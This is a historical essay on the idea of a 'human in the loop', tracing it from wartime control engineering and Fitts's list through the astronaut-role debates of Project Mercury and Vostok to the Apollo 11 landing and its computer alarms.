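# Human in the loop: its history from the space programmes to AI, and its critics

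## The phrase and its origin in control engineering, 1940s to 1958

"Human in the loop" means that a person takes part in running an automated system, for example by steering it or approving its actions in advance. The phrase comes from control engineering, the field concerned with keeping machines on course by constant correction. Lawmakers, companies and armed forces now use it mostly for a safeguard, in the belief that a system is less likely to do serious harm if a person takes part.

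A programmer who approves the actions of an AI agent (an AI system that turns a goal into a plan and carries out the steps with software tools) is a simple example of a human in the loop. Suppose she asks the agent to tidy up a project, and it proposes a command that will delete a folder. The software waits until she presses a key to approve. She is in the loop whether she knows exactly what is in the folder or only glances at the command, as she might at the fortieth request of the afternoon.

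The phrase was an engineering term before it became a promise of safety. The engineers who first put it into print worked on target tracking for the US Navy, and they mainly wanted the person to be accurate.

### How a control loop works

A control loop measures what a system is doing, compares the result with a target, and corrects the difference. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, and turns on the heating if the room is too cold. The warmer room then changes the next measurement. Engineers call this a loop because the effect of each correction returns as new information, or feedback.

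A person can do part of this work. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974), a review written for NATO's aerospace research group, describes the simplest case. A target moves unpredictably, and a display shows the operator only the error, which is the gap between the target and the machine's present position. The operator moves a stick to shrink the gap. The stick moves the machine, which changes the gap on the display, and the operator responds again. An engineer could replace the operator with an electronic amplifier and draw the same diagram. In its literal sense, the phrase means that the signal passes through a person on its way round the loop.

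Writers on automation now distinguish three positions. A human *in* the loop takes part in the system's working cycle, steering it or approving each decision. A human *on* the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in. A human *out of* the loop doesn't steer, approve or watch, although some writers use the term for a person who has lost track of the system. Our programmer is in the loop while she approves each command, on the loop if she lets the agent run and watches the screen, and out of the loop if she goes to lunch while it runs.

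### The gunner and the simple amplifier

The Second World War gave engineers a reason to include human behaviour in their calculations. Girard's *From Cybernetics to Systems Theory in the First Space Age* traces cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, to the problem of automating anti-aircraft fire. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had to anticipate how an enemy pilot would behave while trying to escape the shells.

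In England, the electrical engineer Arnold Tustin measured how gunners moved the controls of a power-driven gun in response to the error they saw. As McRuer and Krendel recount, he hoped to find a roughly linear relation, in which twice the error brings twice the response, because engineers already had a well-developed theory for linear automatic machinery and could apply it to the gunner. The gunners' behaviour was only partly linear, so Tustin split it into a linear portion, which he could put into the equations, and a "remnant" of everything left over. Researchers at the MIT Radiation Laboratory and at Aberdeen Proving Ground, a US Army test site, independently did similar work on guns.

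Two British researchers had warned before the war that pilots' adaptability made a mathematical treatment of controlled flight almost impossible. A pilot who followed one rule in one aircraft would change the rule in the next, perhaps without noticing. McRuer and Krendel reply that the bigger obstacle was the lack of a mature theory of feedback until the early 1940s. But the warning about adaptability was sound, and the problem came up again later.

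It came back in the work of two researchers at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington. *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems* (Birmingham and Taylor, 1954) starts from the observation that, at least over short periods, people respond more precisely and less variably when their task is simpler. *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022), a history and critique of the "human in the loop" vocabulary, quotes the rest of the argument, which is that an operator alters his responses to suit the equipment. This is "a great boon" for the designer, because a person will get the most out of any control system, however inadequate. It is also a nuisance, because an equation that describes a person's behaviour in one system will be wrong for the same person in another.

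Birmingham and Taylor proposed to ask as little as possible of the operator. His behaviour should be mathematically simple and, wherever practicable, "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier". An amplifier multiplies its input by a fixed number, so an operator who acts as one moves the stick in proportion to the gap he sees. He need not estimate how fast the gap is growing, add up past errors, or anticipate where the machine will drift, because the machinery does this for him. Birmingham and Taylor called their two methods "unburdening", in which the equipment takes over calculations from the operator, and "quickening", in which the display shows him sooner what his movements will do.

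This argument has considerable merit, because if a skilled operator can compensate for a bad design, a successful trial does not show that the design is good. According to McRuer and Krendel, compensating also causes stress, demands concentration and reduces the operator's ability to cope with the unexpected. The weak point is the qualification about short periods. Evidence that people track well as amplifiers for a few minutes does not show how well they will do after several hours.

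Birmingham and Taylor discussed safety separately from the human in the loop. As Anderson and Fort read him, Birmingham held that engineers should replace people with mechanical parts whenever feasible. Where safety required somebody to watch the machine anyway, that person should also take over the work of any parts he could outperform. A person could therefore have two roles. As a component he was a working part of the control loop, and as a monitor he watched for its failure. Birmingham and Taylor treated the two roles as entirely separable, and they used "human in the loop" to mean the component, such as a gunner who was there to aim the gun.

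### What a delay of 0.3 seconds does

Later experiments showed that operators' adaptability was less of a barrier to mathematical analysis than Birmingham and Taylor had supposed. McRuer and Krendel present recordings of one highly trained operator with several machines. When the stick set the machine's velocity, the operator acted much like an amplifier, with hand movements that were a scaled copy of the error, about 0.14 seconds late. When the stick set the machine's acceleration, he had to respond to how fast the error was changing, and the delay grew to about 0.43 seconds. These results give the amplifier rule some support, though they come from a single person. More surprisingly, the operator changed his behaviour from one machine to the next so that he and the machine together behaved in much the same way.

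McRuer and Krendel's crossover model describes the operator and machine as a pair, using two quantities. The *delay*, τ, is the time in seconds between a change in the error and the operator's response. The *crossover frequency*, ω, measures how tightly the pair follows the target. The machine closely follows target movements well below this frequency and barely follows those well above it. Engineers give the frequency in radians per second, where one full swing back and forth is 2π, or about 6.3, radians.

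Timing matters because a late correction can make things worse. Suppose that the machine is swinging from side to side across the target. A correction that arrives half a swing late (π radians) pushes the machine further in the direction in which it is already off. In the crossover model, operator and machine together lag by a quarter of a swing (π/2) even if the operator responds instantly. The delay adds a further lag of ω times τ. What is left before the corrections come exactly half a swing late is the *phase margin*:

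phase margin = π/2 − ωτ

For an operator with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the phase margin at a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second is 1.57 − 0.90 = 0.67 radians, or about 38 degrees. At 4 radians per second it is 0.37 radians, or about 21 degrees. It reaches zero at roughly 5.2 radians per second, which is one swing every 1.2 seconds and not especially fast. At that frequency a swing never dies away, and above it the loop is unstable and each swing is larger than the last.

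An operator may go near this limit because following the target more tightly reduces the error. McRuer and Krendel derive a rule of thumb for slowly moving targets. The mean squared error, as a fraction of the target's mean squared movement, is about one third of the squared ratio of the target's highest frequency to the crossover frequency. For a target that moves at up to 1 radian per second, raising the crossover frequency from 3 to 4 radians per second cuts the typical error from about 19% of the target's typical movement to about 14%, but it also uses up nearly half of the phase margin.

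The model covers a practised operator who gives full attention to one display, but not a programmer who reads a command and presses a key. It shows why engineers of the period had to account for the delay a person added to the loop. With a fast enough machine, the person's own corrections could make the system swing out of control.

### Fitts's list

Should a person be in the loop at all? A group of ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University had considered this three years before Birmingham and Taylor's paper, in a study for the board that was planning American air navigation and traffic control. Taylor read a draft as an invited critic. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, compared the strengths of people with those of the machines of their day:

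| People do better at | Machines do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
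| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

The psychologists warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would later build, and much of what the left-hand column lists is no longer exclusive to humans. Yet de Winter and Dodou (2011) observe that researchers were still citing the list sixty years later, despite extensive criticism. They attribute this to the list meeting six criteria that philosophers of science use to appraise theories, including plausibility.

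The passage on monitoring matters more to the history of human oversight. Fitts and colleagues advised great caution about fully automating air traffic control and having people stand by to take over in an emergency. People with little to do for long periods become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. A controller also cannot make intelligent decisions in an emergency without knowing what the traffic is doing and what it was doing shortly before. The person monitoring must therefore stay alert and informed all the time, in a job that Fitts and colleagues thought was about the worst possible for keeping anyone alert.

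They proposed the reverse, that machines should monitor people. For instance, equipment could prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already worked somewhat like this. People kept the traffic moving, while automatic machinery was mainly responsible for preventing collisions.

Fitts and colleagues cited experiments on attention to support their view of monitoring, but they called it a hypothesis that needed testing in real workplaces, and the chairman of the supervising committee expected some readers to dispute it. They also saw a case for keeping people. They suggested that under extreme overload, telephone operators might still get some calls through after an automatic exchange had broken down completely, though they based this only on what they called informed opinion. One of their reviewers made a more basic objection to modelling people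 as machines, because what a person does depends on much besides the information coming in. That objection would apply equally to modelling a person as a simple amplifier.

### The first printed uses

Anderson and Fort searched by hand for the earliest uses of the phrase, trying many combinations of terms, mainly in the Internet Archive but also in Google Scholar. The first clear use they found is in a note on target tracking by Birmingham and others, in a 1958 progress report of the Naval Research Laboratory. They also found similar wording in earlier texts. A 1948 textbook has "components in the loop", but none of the components is a person, and a 1957 paper by Corwin Bennett describes tying the human operator into the control loop of an airborne navigation computer.

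The phrase was in print by 1958, but Anderson and Fort think that engineers were probably using it, or something close to it, in conversation by the mid-1940s. They infer this from the 1948 wording and from a 1963 text by Joseph Shea, a manager of NASA's Apollo programme, who treated "man out of the loop" as one of many catch phrases already in use. The guess is reasonable, but the evidence is thin. A search by hand can find only scanned documents that match the terms tried, and online archives may lack wartime papers on gunnery. Nobody could repeat the search exactly either, because Anderson and Fort give only a few examples of their search terms.

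The related terms came later, and their meanings varied. Besides Shea's remark, early examples of "out of the loop" include a 1966 paper on replacing a person with a mechanism and a 1988 description of the term as military jargon for removing people from a control system altogether. The earliest use of "human on the loop" that Anderson and Fort found dates from 2000. It concerned devices that let people feel virtual museum objects, and "on" seems to have meant something like "hands-on". By 2011 another group was using the term for a person who monitors the planning of drone missions, and a year later a third used it for people who actively guide such planning.

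"Human in the loop" spread just as loosely. By 1988 it could describe a simulation with live participants, and by 1993 it could describe people training an algorithm. Some papers of the 1990s used it for any human involvement at all. Anderson and Fort, who also object to the terms on ethical grounds, found almost no authors who disputed one another's usage. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission defined the phrase as a person's ability to intervene in every decision cycle of a system. This definition requires only that the person be able to intervene, whereas a gunner of the 1940s had to act in every cycle for the gun to follow its target.

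## Project Mercury and the argument over the astronaut's role, 1958 to 1963

Project Mercury was the first American programme to send people into space. NASA, the civilian space agency that Congress created in 1958, gave the work to its Space Task Group, a team of engineers at Langley Field in Virginia. Six astronauts flew between May 1961 and May 1963, each alone in a small capsule, two on short suborbital flights and four in orbit. When the engineers began, nobody knew how well a person could function in weightlessness, so they designed the capsule to fly a whole mission automatically and then had to decide what role the astronaut should have.

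The main source on how NASA decided the astronaut's role is *This New Ocean*, a history of Project Mercury by Loyd Swenson, James Grimwood and Charles Alexander. NASA supported and published the book but says it does not present an official point of view.

### Missile builders and aircraft engineers

Mercury put a capsule on top of a military missile, and missile engineers had different habits from aircraft engineers. Joachim Kuettner led the Army's effort to make its Redstone missile fit to carry a person. *Man-Rating the Machines*, the history's chapter on late 1959, quotes him on the contrast. A pilot needs protection like any passenger, but he is also part of the machine, and his decisions probably do more than anything else to keep him safe. Aircraft engineers had therefore never seen a need for an emergency escape that starts automatically. Missile engineers had spent twenty years on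 range and accuracy, which required automatic control. A failing missile might as well destroy itself, because its warhead is useless anywhere but on the target.

Throughout 1959, Kuettner's colleagues at the Army Ballistic Missile Agency in Huntsville, Alabama, thought of the astronaut as an "occupant" or "passenger". Their reason was safety, since they trusted the Redstone missile less than the Space Task Group did and wanted the escape system to be automatic wherever possible. Fred Brandner, who drew up their proposal, reasoned that a missile has far too many components to put a sensor on each, but that many different faults have the same few effects. He proposed measuring only the missile's attitude (the direction it points) and rate of turn, its electrical supply, and the pressure in its combustion chamber. If any of these went outside set limits, the capsule would separate and come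 down by parachute, without waiting for a human decision.

Safety was used as a reason to leave the person out of the loop before it was used as a reason to include one. The two arguments are compatible because they concern different emergencies. An astronaut may have no time to make a decision if a rocket goes out of control during launch, but may have hours to deal with a fault in orbit.

### The argument in the Space Task Group

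*Man-Rating the Machines* describes "long and hard arguments" inside the Space Task Group over whether to consider the astronaut "in the loop" or "out of the loop" in performing various tasks. Most of the group's engineers came from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the aircraft research agency that NASA had replaced, and they usually voted for as active an astronaut as possible. The history cites no document for this passage and doesn't report who said what, so it is weak evidence for the exact words that engineers used in 1959. It is better evidence that they argued over one task at a time.

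Outsiders made more sweeping claims. John Pierce, the research chief of Bell Telephone Laboratories, thought nothing could ruin a flight as thoroughly as "a skilled space pilot with his hands itching for the controls". Flight controllers who had guided supersonic interceptors from the ground had little enthusiasm for manual overrides. Paul Campbell, who headed space medicine at the Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine, believed that machines had recently advanced far beyond human capability. Brigadier General Homer Boushey of the Air Force disagreed, predicting that the gain in reliability alone would more than justify carrying a pilot.

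The astronauts, all military test pilots, argued their own case. In October 1959 Donald Slayton told a meeting of fellow test pilots that some engineers half-seriously wished they didn't have to worry about "the bloody astronaut", and that some military men wondered whether a chimpanzee might do as well. He replied to the engineers that removing the astronaut would leave people with no place in space, which assumes the point at issue. He also remarked that if non-pilots could do the job, pilots would soon be dinosaurs. That explains why he cared, but it doesn't show that the capsule needed a pilot. His better argument was that experimental test pilots had the most practice in observing and analysing an unfamiliar machine under bad conditions, and an early spacecraft was certain to be unfamiliar.

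Equipment trouble probably changed opinion more than speeches did. *Machine-Rating the Men*, the history's next chapter, recounts that by the middle of 1960 the developers had lost much of their faith in automatic systems and begun to think it might be simpler to train people towards perfection than to make the machinery faultless. In April 1960 Edward Jones, the chief psychologist at McDonnell Aircraft, which built the capsule, argued publicly that the astronaut was an integral part of the system and would raise the chance of success. He wanted the astronauts to keep practising long after they had stopped visibly improving, so that their responses would hold up under stress.

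### What the capsule left to the astronaut

A Mercury astronaut could control the capsule's attitude, meaning its pitch (nose up or down), yaw (left or right) and roll, but he could not fly to a different orbit. Attitude mattered most at the end of the flight, when the retrorockets fired to slow the capsule and bring it down, because a capsule pointing the wrong way would land in the wrong place.

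Boynton (1964), in *The Pilot's Role During Mercury Systems Failures*, a review by a NASA engineer of the orbital flights, describes an ordinary control loop. Gyroscopes registered the attitude, and horizon scanners, which detected the edge of the Earth, corrected the gyroscopes when they drifted. An electronic unit compared the result with the attitude it was meant to hold and fired small hydrogen peroxide jets called thrusters. The sensors then picked up the movement. This loop needed nobody, but the astronaut could replace parts of it with a control stick:

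| Control mode | What the astronaut did | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Chose a setting and watched | Electricity, sensors, the automatic system's fuel |
| Rate command | Set how fast the capsule should turn, which the equipment then maintained | Electricity, sensors, a separate "manual" fuel supply |
| Fly-by-wire | Fired the thrusters through electrical switches | Electricity, the automatic system's fuel |
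| Manual proportional | Opened the thruster valves through a mechanical linkage | The manual fuel supply |

Rate command came closest to what Birmingham and Taylor had recommended, because the equipment did the harder part of the work. In fly-by-wire and manual proportional control, once the capsule began to turn, it kept turning until the astronaut fired an opposing thruster. NASA nevertheless removed rate command from the last capsule because the system was heavy and used a lot of fuel.

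A chain of timers, relays and switches ran the main events of the flight, some only milliseconds apart. The instrument panel had a light for each major event and a button beside it. If a light did not come on in time, the astronaut could start the event himself. He could also prevent an automatic step that would have been disastrous. An interlock that became important later stopped the automatic system from firing the retrorockets unless the sensors showed that the capsule's attitude was within set limits. The same limits applied to commands from the ground, and only the astronaut could bypass them.

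Engineers added much of the manual equipment late. *Machine-Rating the Men* describes how they developed fly-by-wire and rate command during 1959 and added handles and pull rings that duplicated virtually every automatic function. The astronauts had some part in this. Each followed one area of the engineering, and John Glenn took the cockpit layout. *Seven Astronauts-In-Training*, a section of the same chapter, credits these assignments with "some direct effect" on the cockpit, the hatch and the window. The cautious wording fits, because several groups were pushing the design in the same direction.

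The new window, on the centre line directly in front of the astronaut, let him judge the capsule's attitude by the horizon, without gyroscopes, scanners or electricity. He could therefore still judge it if the automatic system failed.

### The Soviet choice

Soviet engineers gave the person on board much less to do. The historian Slava Gerovitch compares the two programmes in a chapter of *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, edited by Dick and Launius (2006). Vostok, the spacecraft in which Yuri Gagarin circled the Earth on 12 April 1961, was fully automatic and first flew without a person, like Mercury. But its panel had only 4 switches, compared with Mercury's 56. In an emergency, a cosmonaut could only turn Vostok to the correct attitude and fire its retrorocket. Most of Vostok's designers saw the cosmonaut as a weak link. Konstantin Feoktistov, one of the most senior, told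 the cosmonauts that automatic systems would in principle do everything, to rule out accidental human errors.

The designers also feared that a cosmonaut might lose his mental balance in orbit, a worry that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev raised nine days before Gagarin's flight. They put a digital lock on the manual controls. After debating whether to radio the combination to Gagarin in an emergency, they put it on board in a sealed envelope. He would have had to open the envelope and enter the number before he could steer.

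Gerovitch gives good reasons to doubt that professional background explains the difference, although many cosmonauts attributed it to the Soviet engineers' training in rocketry and the Americans' in aircraft. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, had started out building gliders. Mikhail Tikhonravov, a rocket designer, wanted Vostok's controls to be completely manual. Pavel Tsybin, who came from aircraft design, later argued for exploring the Moon with automatic craft.

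Spacecraft designers preferred to explain Vostok's automation by weight. Vostok weighed about 4.5 tons and the American capsule less than 2, so the Soviet engineers could install duplicate sets of automatic equipment. But they could have used the extra weight for better manual controls instead, and they admitted that they needed the duplicates because single units were so unreliable. The doctors did not insist on automation either. The leading physician, Vladimir Yazdovskii, wanted to give Gagarin more to do, while Korolev wanted him to touch nothing.

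The same doubt applies to the American story. Kuettner worked for a missile agency, but he had been a test pilot and tested a piloted version of the V-1 flying bomb in 1944. The aircraft engineers of the Space Task Group, meanwhile, had started with a capsule that could fly with nobody aboard. Their training inclined them towards giving the astronaut an active role, but it did not settle how active that role would be.

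### Glenn's three orbits

In November 1961, before it put an astronaut in orbit, NASA launched a capsule carrying a chimpanzee on a planned three-orbit flight. One of the small thrusters that controlled roll failed, and the capsule kept drifting to the edge of its permitted attitude. Each time, the automatic system fired a much larger thruster to bring it back, which wasted fuel. Flight controllers brought the capsule down after two orbits to make sure enough fuel remained for the descent.

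Glenn flew the same kind of mission, Mercury-Atlas 6, on 20 February 1962. About an hour and a half after lift-off, a small yaw thruster began to malfunction. He switched repeatedly between automatic control and fly-by-wire until the thruster recovered, but the opposite one failed almost at once. Boynton lists four failures in all, covering the automatic system's small pitch and yaw thrusters. Glenn switched to manual proportional control, which had its own thrusters and fuel, and completed the three orbits. Boynton concluded that without Glenn the flight would have ended early, for the same reason as the chimpanzee's.

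This is unusually good evidence for so small a programme, since much the same fault occurred once with a pilot and once without. It shows that a pilot could save a mission, but not that he saved a life, because the thruster failures alone did not put Glenn in danger. *Man-Rating the Machines* notes that the engineers also distinguished between the two, ranking the pilot's safety above the success of the mission, though they made this ranking explicit only after many technical arguments.

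A second fault on the flight seemed to threaten Glenn's life. A switch indicated that the heat shield had come loose, and without it the capsule would burn up on re-entry. The retrorocket package was strapped over the shield, and the automatic sequence would normally have thrown it off after the rockets fired. Flight controllers decided that Glenn should keep the package on to hold the shield in place until air pressure took over, so he overrode the sequence. The switch turned out to be faulty and the shield secure. Boynton states that the capsule would have come back safely either way, but the override would have been necessary if the signal had been correct. The episode shows the value of being able to interrupt an automatic sequence, although the judgement came largely from the ground and rested on false information.

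NASA made one automatic task manual as a result of the flight. A small parachute had opened too early, and exhaustive testing never established why, so on later flights the astronaut deployed it by hand.

### Carpenter's overshoot and Cooper's re-entry

Scott Carpenter repeated Glenn's mission in May 1962. The capsule's horizon scanner gave a false pitch reading, so the automatic system pointed the capsule too far down and Carpenter's attitude indicator was also wrong. The flight plan was so full that neither he nor the controllers clearly recognised the fault until late in the flight. Just before the retrorockets were due to fire, he checked the automatic system again, saw a large pitch error and hurried to correct it. While doing so he let the capsule swing in yaw, and it was about 27 degrees off when the rockets fired. It landed about 250 nautical miles beyond the target.

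Boynton calculates that an unmanned capsule with the same fault would have overshot by only about 50 nautical miles if its retrorockets had fired. He notes that they might not have, because the false reading could have kept the apparent attitude outside the interlock's limits. Carpenter bypassed the interlock and fired the rockets himself. Boynton's summary nevertheless states that the landing error would "undoubtedly" have been much greater without the pilot, although his own analysis leaves that open. Christensen, in *Psychological Aspects of Extended Manned Space Flight*, wrote that this flight and Glenn's could not have gone so well without their pilots' contributions. But while Carpenter probably prevented a serious delay in the descent, he also caused most of the landing error.

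Gordon Cooper's flight, Mercury-Atlas 9, began on 15 May 1963 and lasted about 34 hours. The first eighteen orbits went almost entirely to plan. On the nineteenth, an indicator wrongly showed that the capsule had started to re-enter the atmosphere. Moisture had caused short circuits in the automatic control system, which closed a relay that should close only when the capsule begins to slow down. This locked the system into its re-entry setting, so it could not hold the attitude that the retrorockets required. Later the main supply of alternating current shut down, and then the standby supply. Cooper now had no automatic control and no instruments to show the capsule's attitude.

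Cooper still had needles showing how fast the capsule was turning, both kinds of manual control, and the window. During the last night of the flight, he lined the capsule up by the stars and clouds. He finished his checklists with plenty of time to spare, then fired the retrorockets by hand shortly after an orbital sunrise. The rockets burned for 22 seconds, pushing the capsule off line. Cooper looked back and forth between the Earth and the needles, shading his eyes with his left hand because the glare made the needles hard to see. For the first 19 seconds, he kept the rate of turn within 2 degrees per second in pitch and roll and 5 in yaw.

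Re-entry was harder to control. The capsule swung from side to side, up to about 10 degrees each way, and at the peak a full swing took about 0.9 seconds, which left little time for a person to react. Cooper used fly-by-wire and manual proportional control together to get enough thrust. He accidentally fired a large yaw thruster, which made the swings worse, and at the greatest deceleration the force briefly pulled his arm off the stick. He still kept control and landed about 4 miles from the recovery ship.

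On this flight the pilot did save his own life by taking manual control. Boynton concludes that otherwise the capsule would never have reached the right attitude and the retrorockets would not have fired. Drag from the upper atmosphere would have brought it down two or three days later, after the oxygen and other supplies had run out.

### What the rescues depended on

Boynton credits the pilot with an "irreplaceable capacity" to recognise unpredictable events and act on them. His evidence supports a narrower claim, because Cooper could use his judgement only through equipment that engineers had kept separate from the automatic system. He needed the window to see which way the capsule was pointing and his own control to fire the retrorockets. An equally skilled pilot would have died in the pure passenger capsule that some people wanted in 1959.

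Training mattered too, as Boynton stresses. Each astronaut had spent about eight hours in a planetarium learning to recognise stars and navigate by them, and long hours in simulators rehearsing the mission. Cooper had last practised retrofire with this combination of window and needles much earlier in his training, but he knew the separate skills well. The Space Task Group's analysts put ten times as much effort into planning for abnormal missions as for normal ones.

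Carpenter had the same training as Cooper and also had a window, but he missed his landing target by 250 nautical miles. One likely reason is that Cooper had more than four hours between the first warning and firing the retrorockets, whereas Carpenter understood his problem only when he was about to fire them. Cooper's attitude instruments had also clearly failed, while Carpenter's pitch indicator was still giving readings but wrong ones, which may be worse. With only one flight of each kind, nobody can separate these causes from differences between the two men.

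The comparison behind all these verdicts is also flawed. Boynton, a NASA engineer reviewing NASA's flights, compared each pilot with the automatic equipment in his capsule. A fairer comparison would be with an uncrewed capsule whose designers had left out the oxygen and the cabin and used the weight saved for spare automatic equipment. Some of the faults would not have arisen in such a capsule. On Walter Schirra's flight in October 1962, the main fault the pilot corrected was the temperature of his own suit. Engineers could also have let ground controllers bypass the retrorocket interlock. Boynton partly concedes the point about equipment. He argues that automation able to replace the astronaut would be too heavy and complex "under our present state of technology", which makes the case for the pilot depend on the technology of 1964.

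Christopher Kraft, the chief flight director, later wrote that the "addition of Man to the loop" had turned the programme's philosophy around by 180 degrees, because success had come to depend on a person backing up automatic equipment that could fail. Birmingham and Taylor had kept the roles of component and monitor apart, but a Mercury astronaut combined them. He could monitor the automatic system for most of a flight, and when it failed he took its place as a component of the control loop. NASA's engineers applied the lesson to their next spacecraft, and Boynton reports that by 1964 they had designed many Gemini and Apollo systems to be operated mainly or only by manual control.

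## Apollo and the change from pilot to supervisor, 1961 to 1978

In May 1961, six weeks after Gagarin's flight, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. Project Apollo landed astronauts there six times between July 1969 and December 1972. Kennedy's goal required a person on board, but Gagarin had flown in Vostok with almost nothing to do. NASA therefore had to decide again what the astronaut would do, now in a spacecraft with a programmable computer, which the Mercury capsule had lacked.

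### Joseph Shea and the catch phrases

Joseph Shea, the deputy director of NASA's Office of Manned Space Flight, discussed the question in a paper for a conference in Dallas in April 1963. Anderson and Fort report that he treated "man out of the loop" as one of many catch phrases already in use, along with "across the loop". He compared the tasks people do best with those automatic systems do best, and suggested that arguments about being out of the loop were often about semantics.

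He was partly right. A Mercury astronaut watching the automatic system hold his capsule steady was not part of the control loop at that moment, but he could take over. Two engineers could therefore agree about every switch in the cabin and still disagree about whether he was "in the loop". But a disagreement about which controls the cabin should have was not semantic. Three weeks after the conference, Cooper survived by using manual controls that a capsule designed only for passengers would not have had.

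Shea had worked on the radio guidance of the Titan I missile before NASA hired him, according to Hack the Moon's short biography, *Joseph Francis Shea*. In *Computer Design Problems for the Space Environment*, Shea (1962) argued that complex missions would need sophisticated computers on board. In an interview with NASA (1998), he recalled that when he wrote Apollo's first specifications, he allowed one chance in a thousand of losing the astronauts and set the chance of a successful mission at about 90 percent. He then tried to turn these figures into reliability requirements for every element of the system. An engineer working this way has reason to give a task to a person only if doing so improves these odds.

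Shea's catch phrase was "man optimized in the system". He thought people should give up the tasks that automatic systems could do, though he admitted he had feared that Apollo might be "one of the last battlefields" between people and machines. Not everyone in Dallas agreed. NASA's *Proceedings of the Second Manned Space Flight Meeting* (1964) include a paper by William Blatz of McDonnell Aircraft on Gemini, the two-person spacecraft that flew between Mercury and Apollo. In Blatz's design the crew decided when to abort, when to begin a rendezvous and when to return to Earth, and manoeuvred the craft by hand, while controllers on the ground only monitored and advised.

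### How Apollo divided the work

Test pilots had hoped for even more, and David Mindell, a historian of technology, describes their campaign in his chapter of the collection by Dick and Launius. In 1960 Neil Armstrong, then a research pilot, and two colleagues reported on simulations in which pilots steered a multistage rocket into orbit under heavy acceleration. They argued that a pilot who travels as a passenger is "very expensive cargo", whereas a pilot in the control loop might make the launch more reliable. NASA did not let the astronauts steer the Saturn rocket off the launch pad, and Mindell grants that it had a good technical argument for refusing. Computers also flew the craft to the Moon, into lunar orbit, home again and through re-entry. The crew would handle docking and the lunar landing, both with a computer's help.

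Even the job titles changed in the pilots' favour. NASA first called the three crew members the pilot, the co-pilot and the systems engineer. It later renamed them the commander, the command module pilot and the lunar module pilot, although the lunar module pilot would fly the lander only as a backup.

The Instrumentation Laboratory at MIT, which designed the computer, had built guidance systems for missiles, but never a computer that a person would operate in flight. In a paper from the laboratory, *Man-Machine Design for the Apollo Navigation, Guidance, and Control System*, Nevins (1967) describes Apollo as the first crewed American spacecraft whose crew could navigate and guide it using only on-board equipment. Mindell notes that, in practice, ground stations did most of the navigation.

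Each mission carried two of these computers, one in the command module that stayed in lunar orbit and one in the lander. American Scientist's *Moonshot Computing* (2019) describes what the lander's computer did during the descent. The computer first worked out the craft's position, speed and orientation from gyroscopes and accelerometers, and later also from a radar that measured height. It then calculated a path to the landing site, swivelled the engine's nozzle to stay on that path, and adjusted the thrust to control the speed of descent. It repeated these steps every two seconds with new measurements.

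This is a control loop like the gunner's, but a person would have struggled to run it by hand. A craft balanced on its exhaust is unstable, like a broomstick standing on a palm, and the lander grew lighter and its balance shifted as it burned fuel. The computer did all this with about 70 kilobytes of memory, while also updating the cockpit displays and responding to commands the astronauts entered on a small keypad.

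The crew contributed most in the last 500 feet of the descent, because nobody could know in advance exactly what the ground would look like. The computer could steer accurately to a chosen spot but could not detect boulders there. The astronaut could look out of the window and, if there were any, pick another spot.

### The descent of Apollo 11

Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin began their final descent on 20 July 1969, while Michael Collins stayed in orbit. About five minutes later the display showed a "program alarm" with the number 1202. Neither man knew whether it meant they should abort the landing.

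The computer had more work than it could finish. Its one processor switched between jobs in order of priority, and each job held one of eight small blocks of memory until it was done. According to American Scientist, a mismatch between two power supplies made a radar send the computer up to 12,800 meaningless pulses a second. Counting each pulse took about 12 millionths of a second, so at that rate the pulses used about 15% of the computer's capacity, more than the 10% margin the designers had left.

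The largest job, which did the navigation, guidance and control, therefore took longer than its two seconds. The computer started each new round before the previous one had finished, and the unfinished rounds still held their memory. When a new job needed a ninth block, the program raised the alarm, cleared out all the jobs and restarted the most important ones. This took a few thousandths of a second, and the engine and steering kept working throughout.

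Steve Bales, the guidance officer in Houston, had to decide whether to continue. He had a list of alarm codes and could consult experts from NASA and MIT in a back room. He said "Go", and said it again after each of four more alarms before touchdown.

Don Eyles, one of the MIT programmers, was listening in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and later told MIT Technology Review's *Apollo's Rocket Scientists* (2009) that he would have aborted. The flight controllers knew less than he did about the inside of the program, but they had run simulations with similar alarms and found that the lander kept flying. Bales was monitoring an automatic process that he had the power to stop. His most useful act was to let it continue, which he could do with some confidence because of the simulations.

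The second difficulty, unrelated to the alarms, was the landing site. As the lander approached the surface, Armstrong saw that it was heading for a crater surrounded by boulders. He switched to a mode that Eyles calls "semi-manual" and flew on to smoother ground. He used a stick to set the lander's tilt, which determined where it drifted, and a switch to make it descend faster or more slowly. The computer worked out how to fire the small thrusters to produce the tilt and how far to open the main engine's throttle for the rate of descent.

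Mindell compares this to what engineers now call fly-by-wire, in which the stick sends commands to software and the software controls the craft. On Mercury, the term meant that the astronaut fired the thrusters himself through electrical switches. Armstrong's task was closer to Mercury's rate command. He was still in the loop, but the software ran a second, faster loop inside his.

### The story of the pilot who took over

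After the landing, people disagreed about who was to blame for the alarms. The press reported a bug in the program. MIT's engineers replied that the astronauts had left on equipment that fed unnecessary data to the computer, and the checklist may have been at fault for not telling them to turn it off. According to Mindell, NASA presented the landing as the victory of a skilled human operator over fallible automation.

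That story conflates the computer alarms with the manual landing. Armstrong landed by hand because the ground was rough, not because the computer had failed, and the computer kept stabilising the craft while he did it. Mindell himself is a little imprecise when he writes that the alarm "required human intervention". According to American Scientist, the software recovered by itself each time. Human judgement still contributed, because someone had to decide against an abort.

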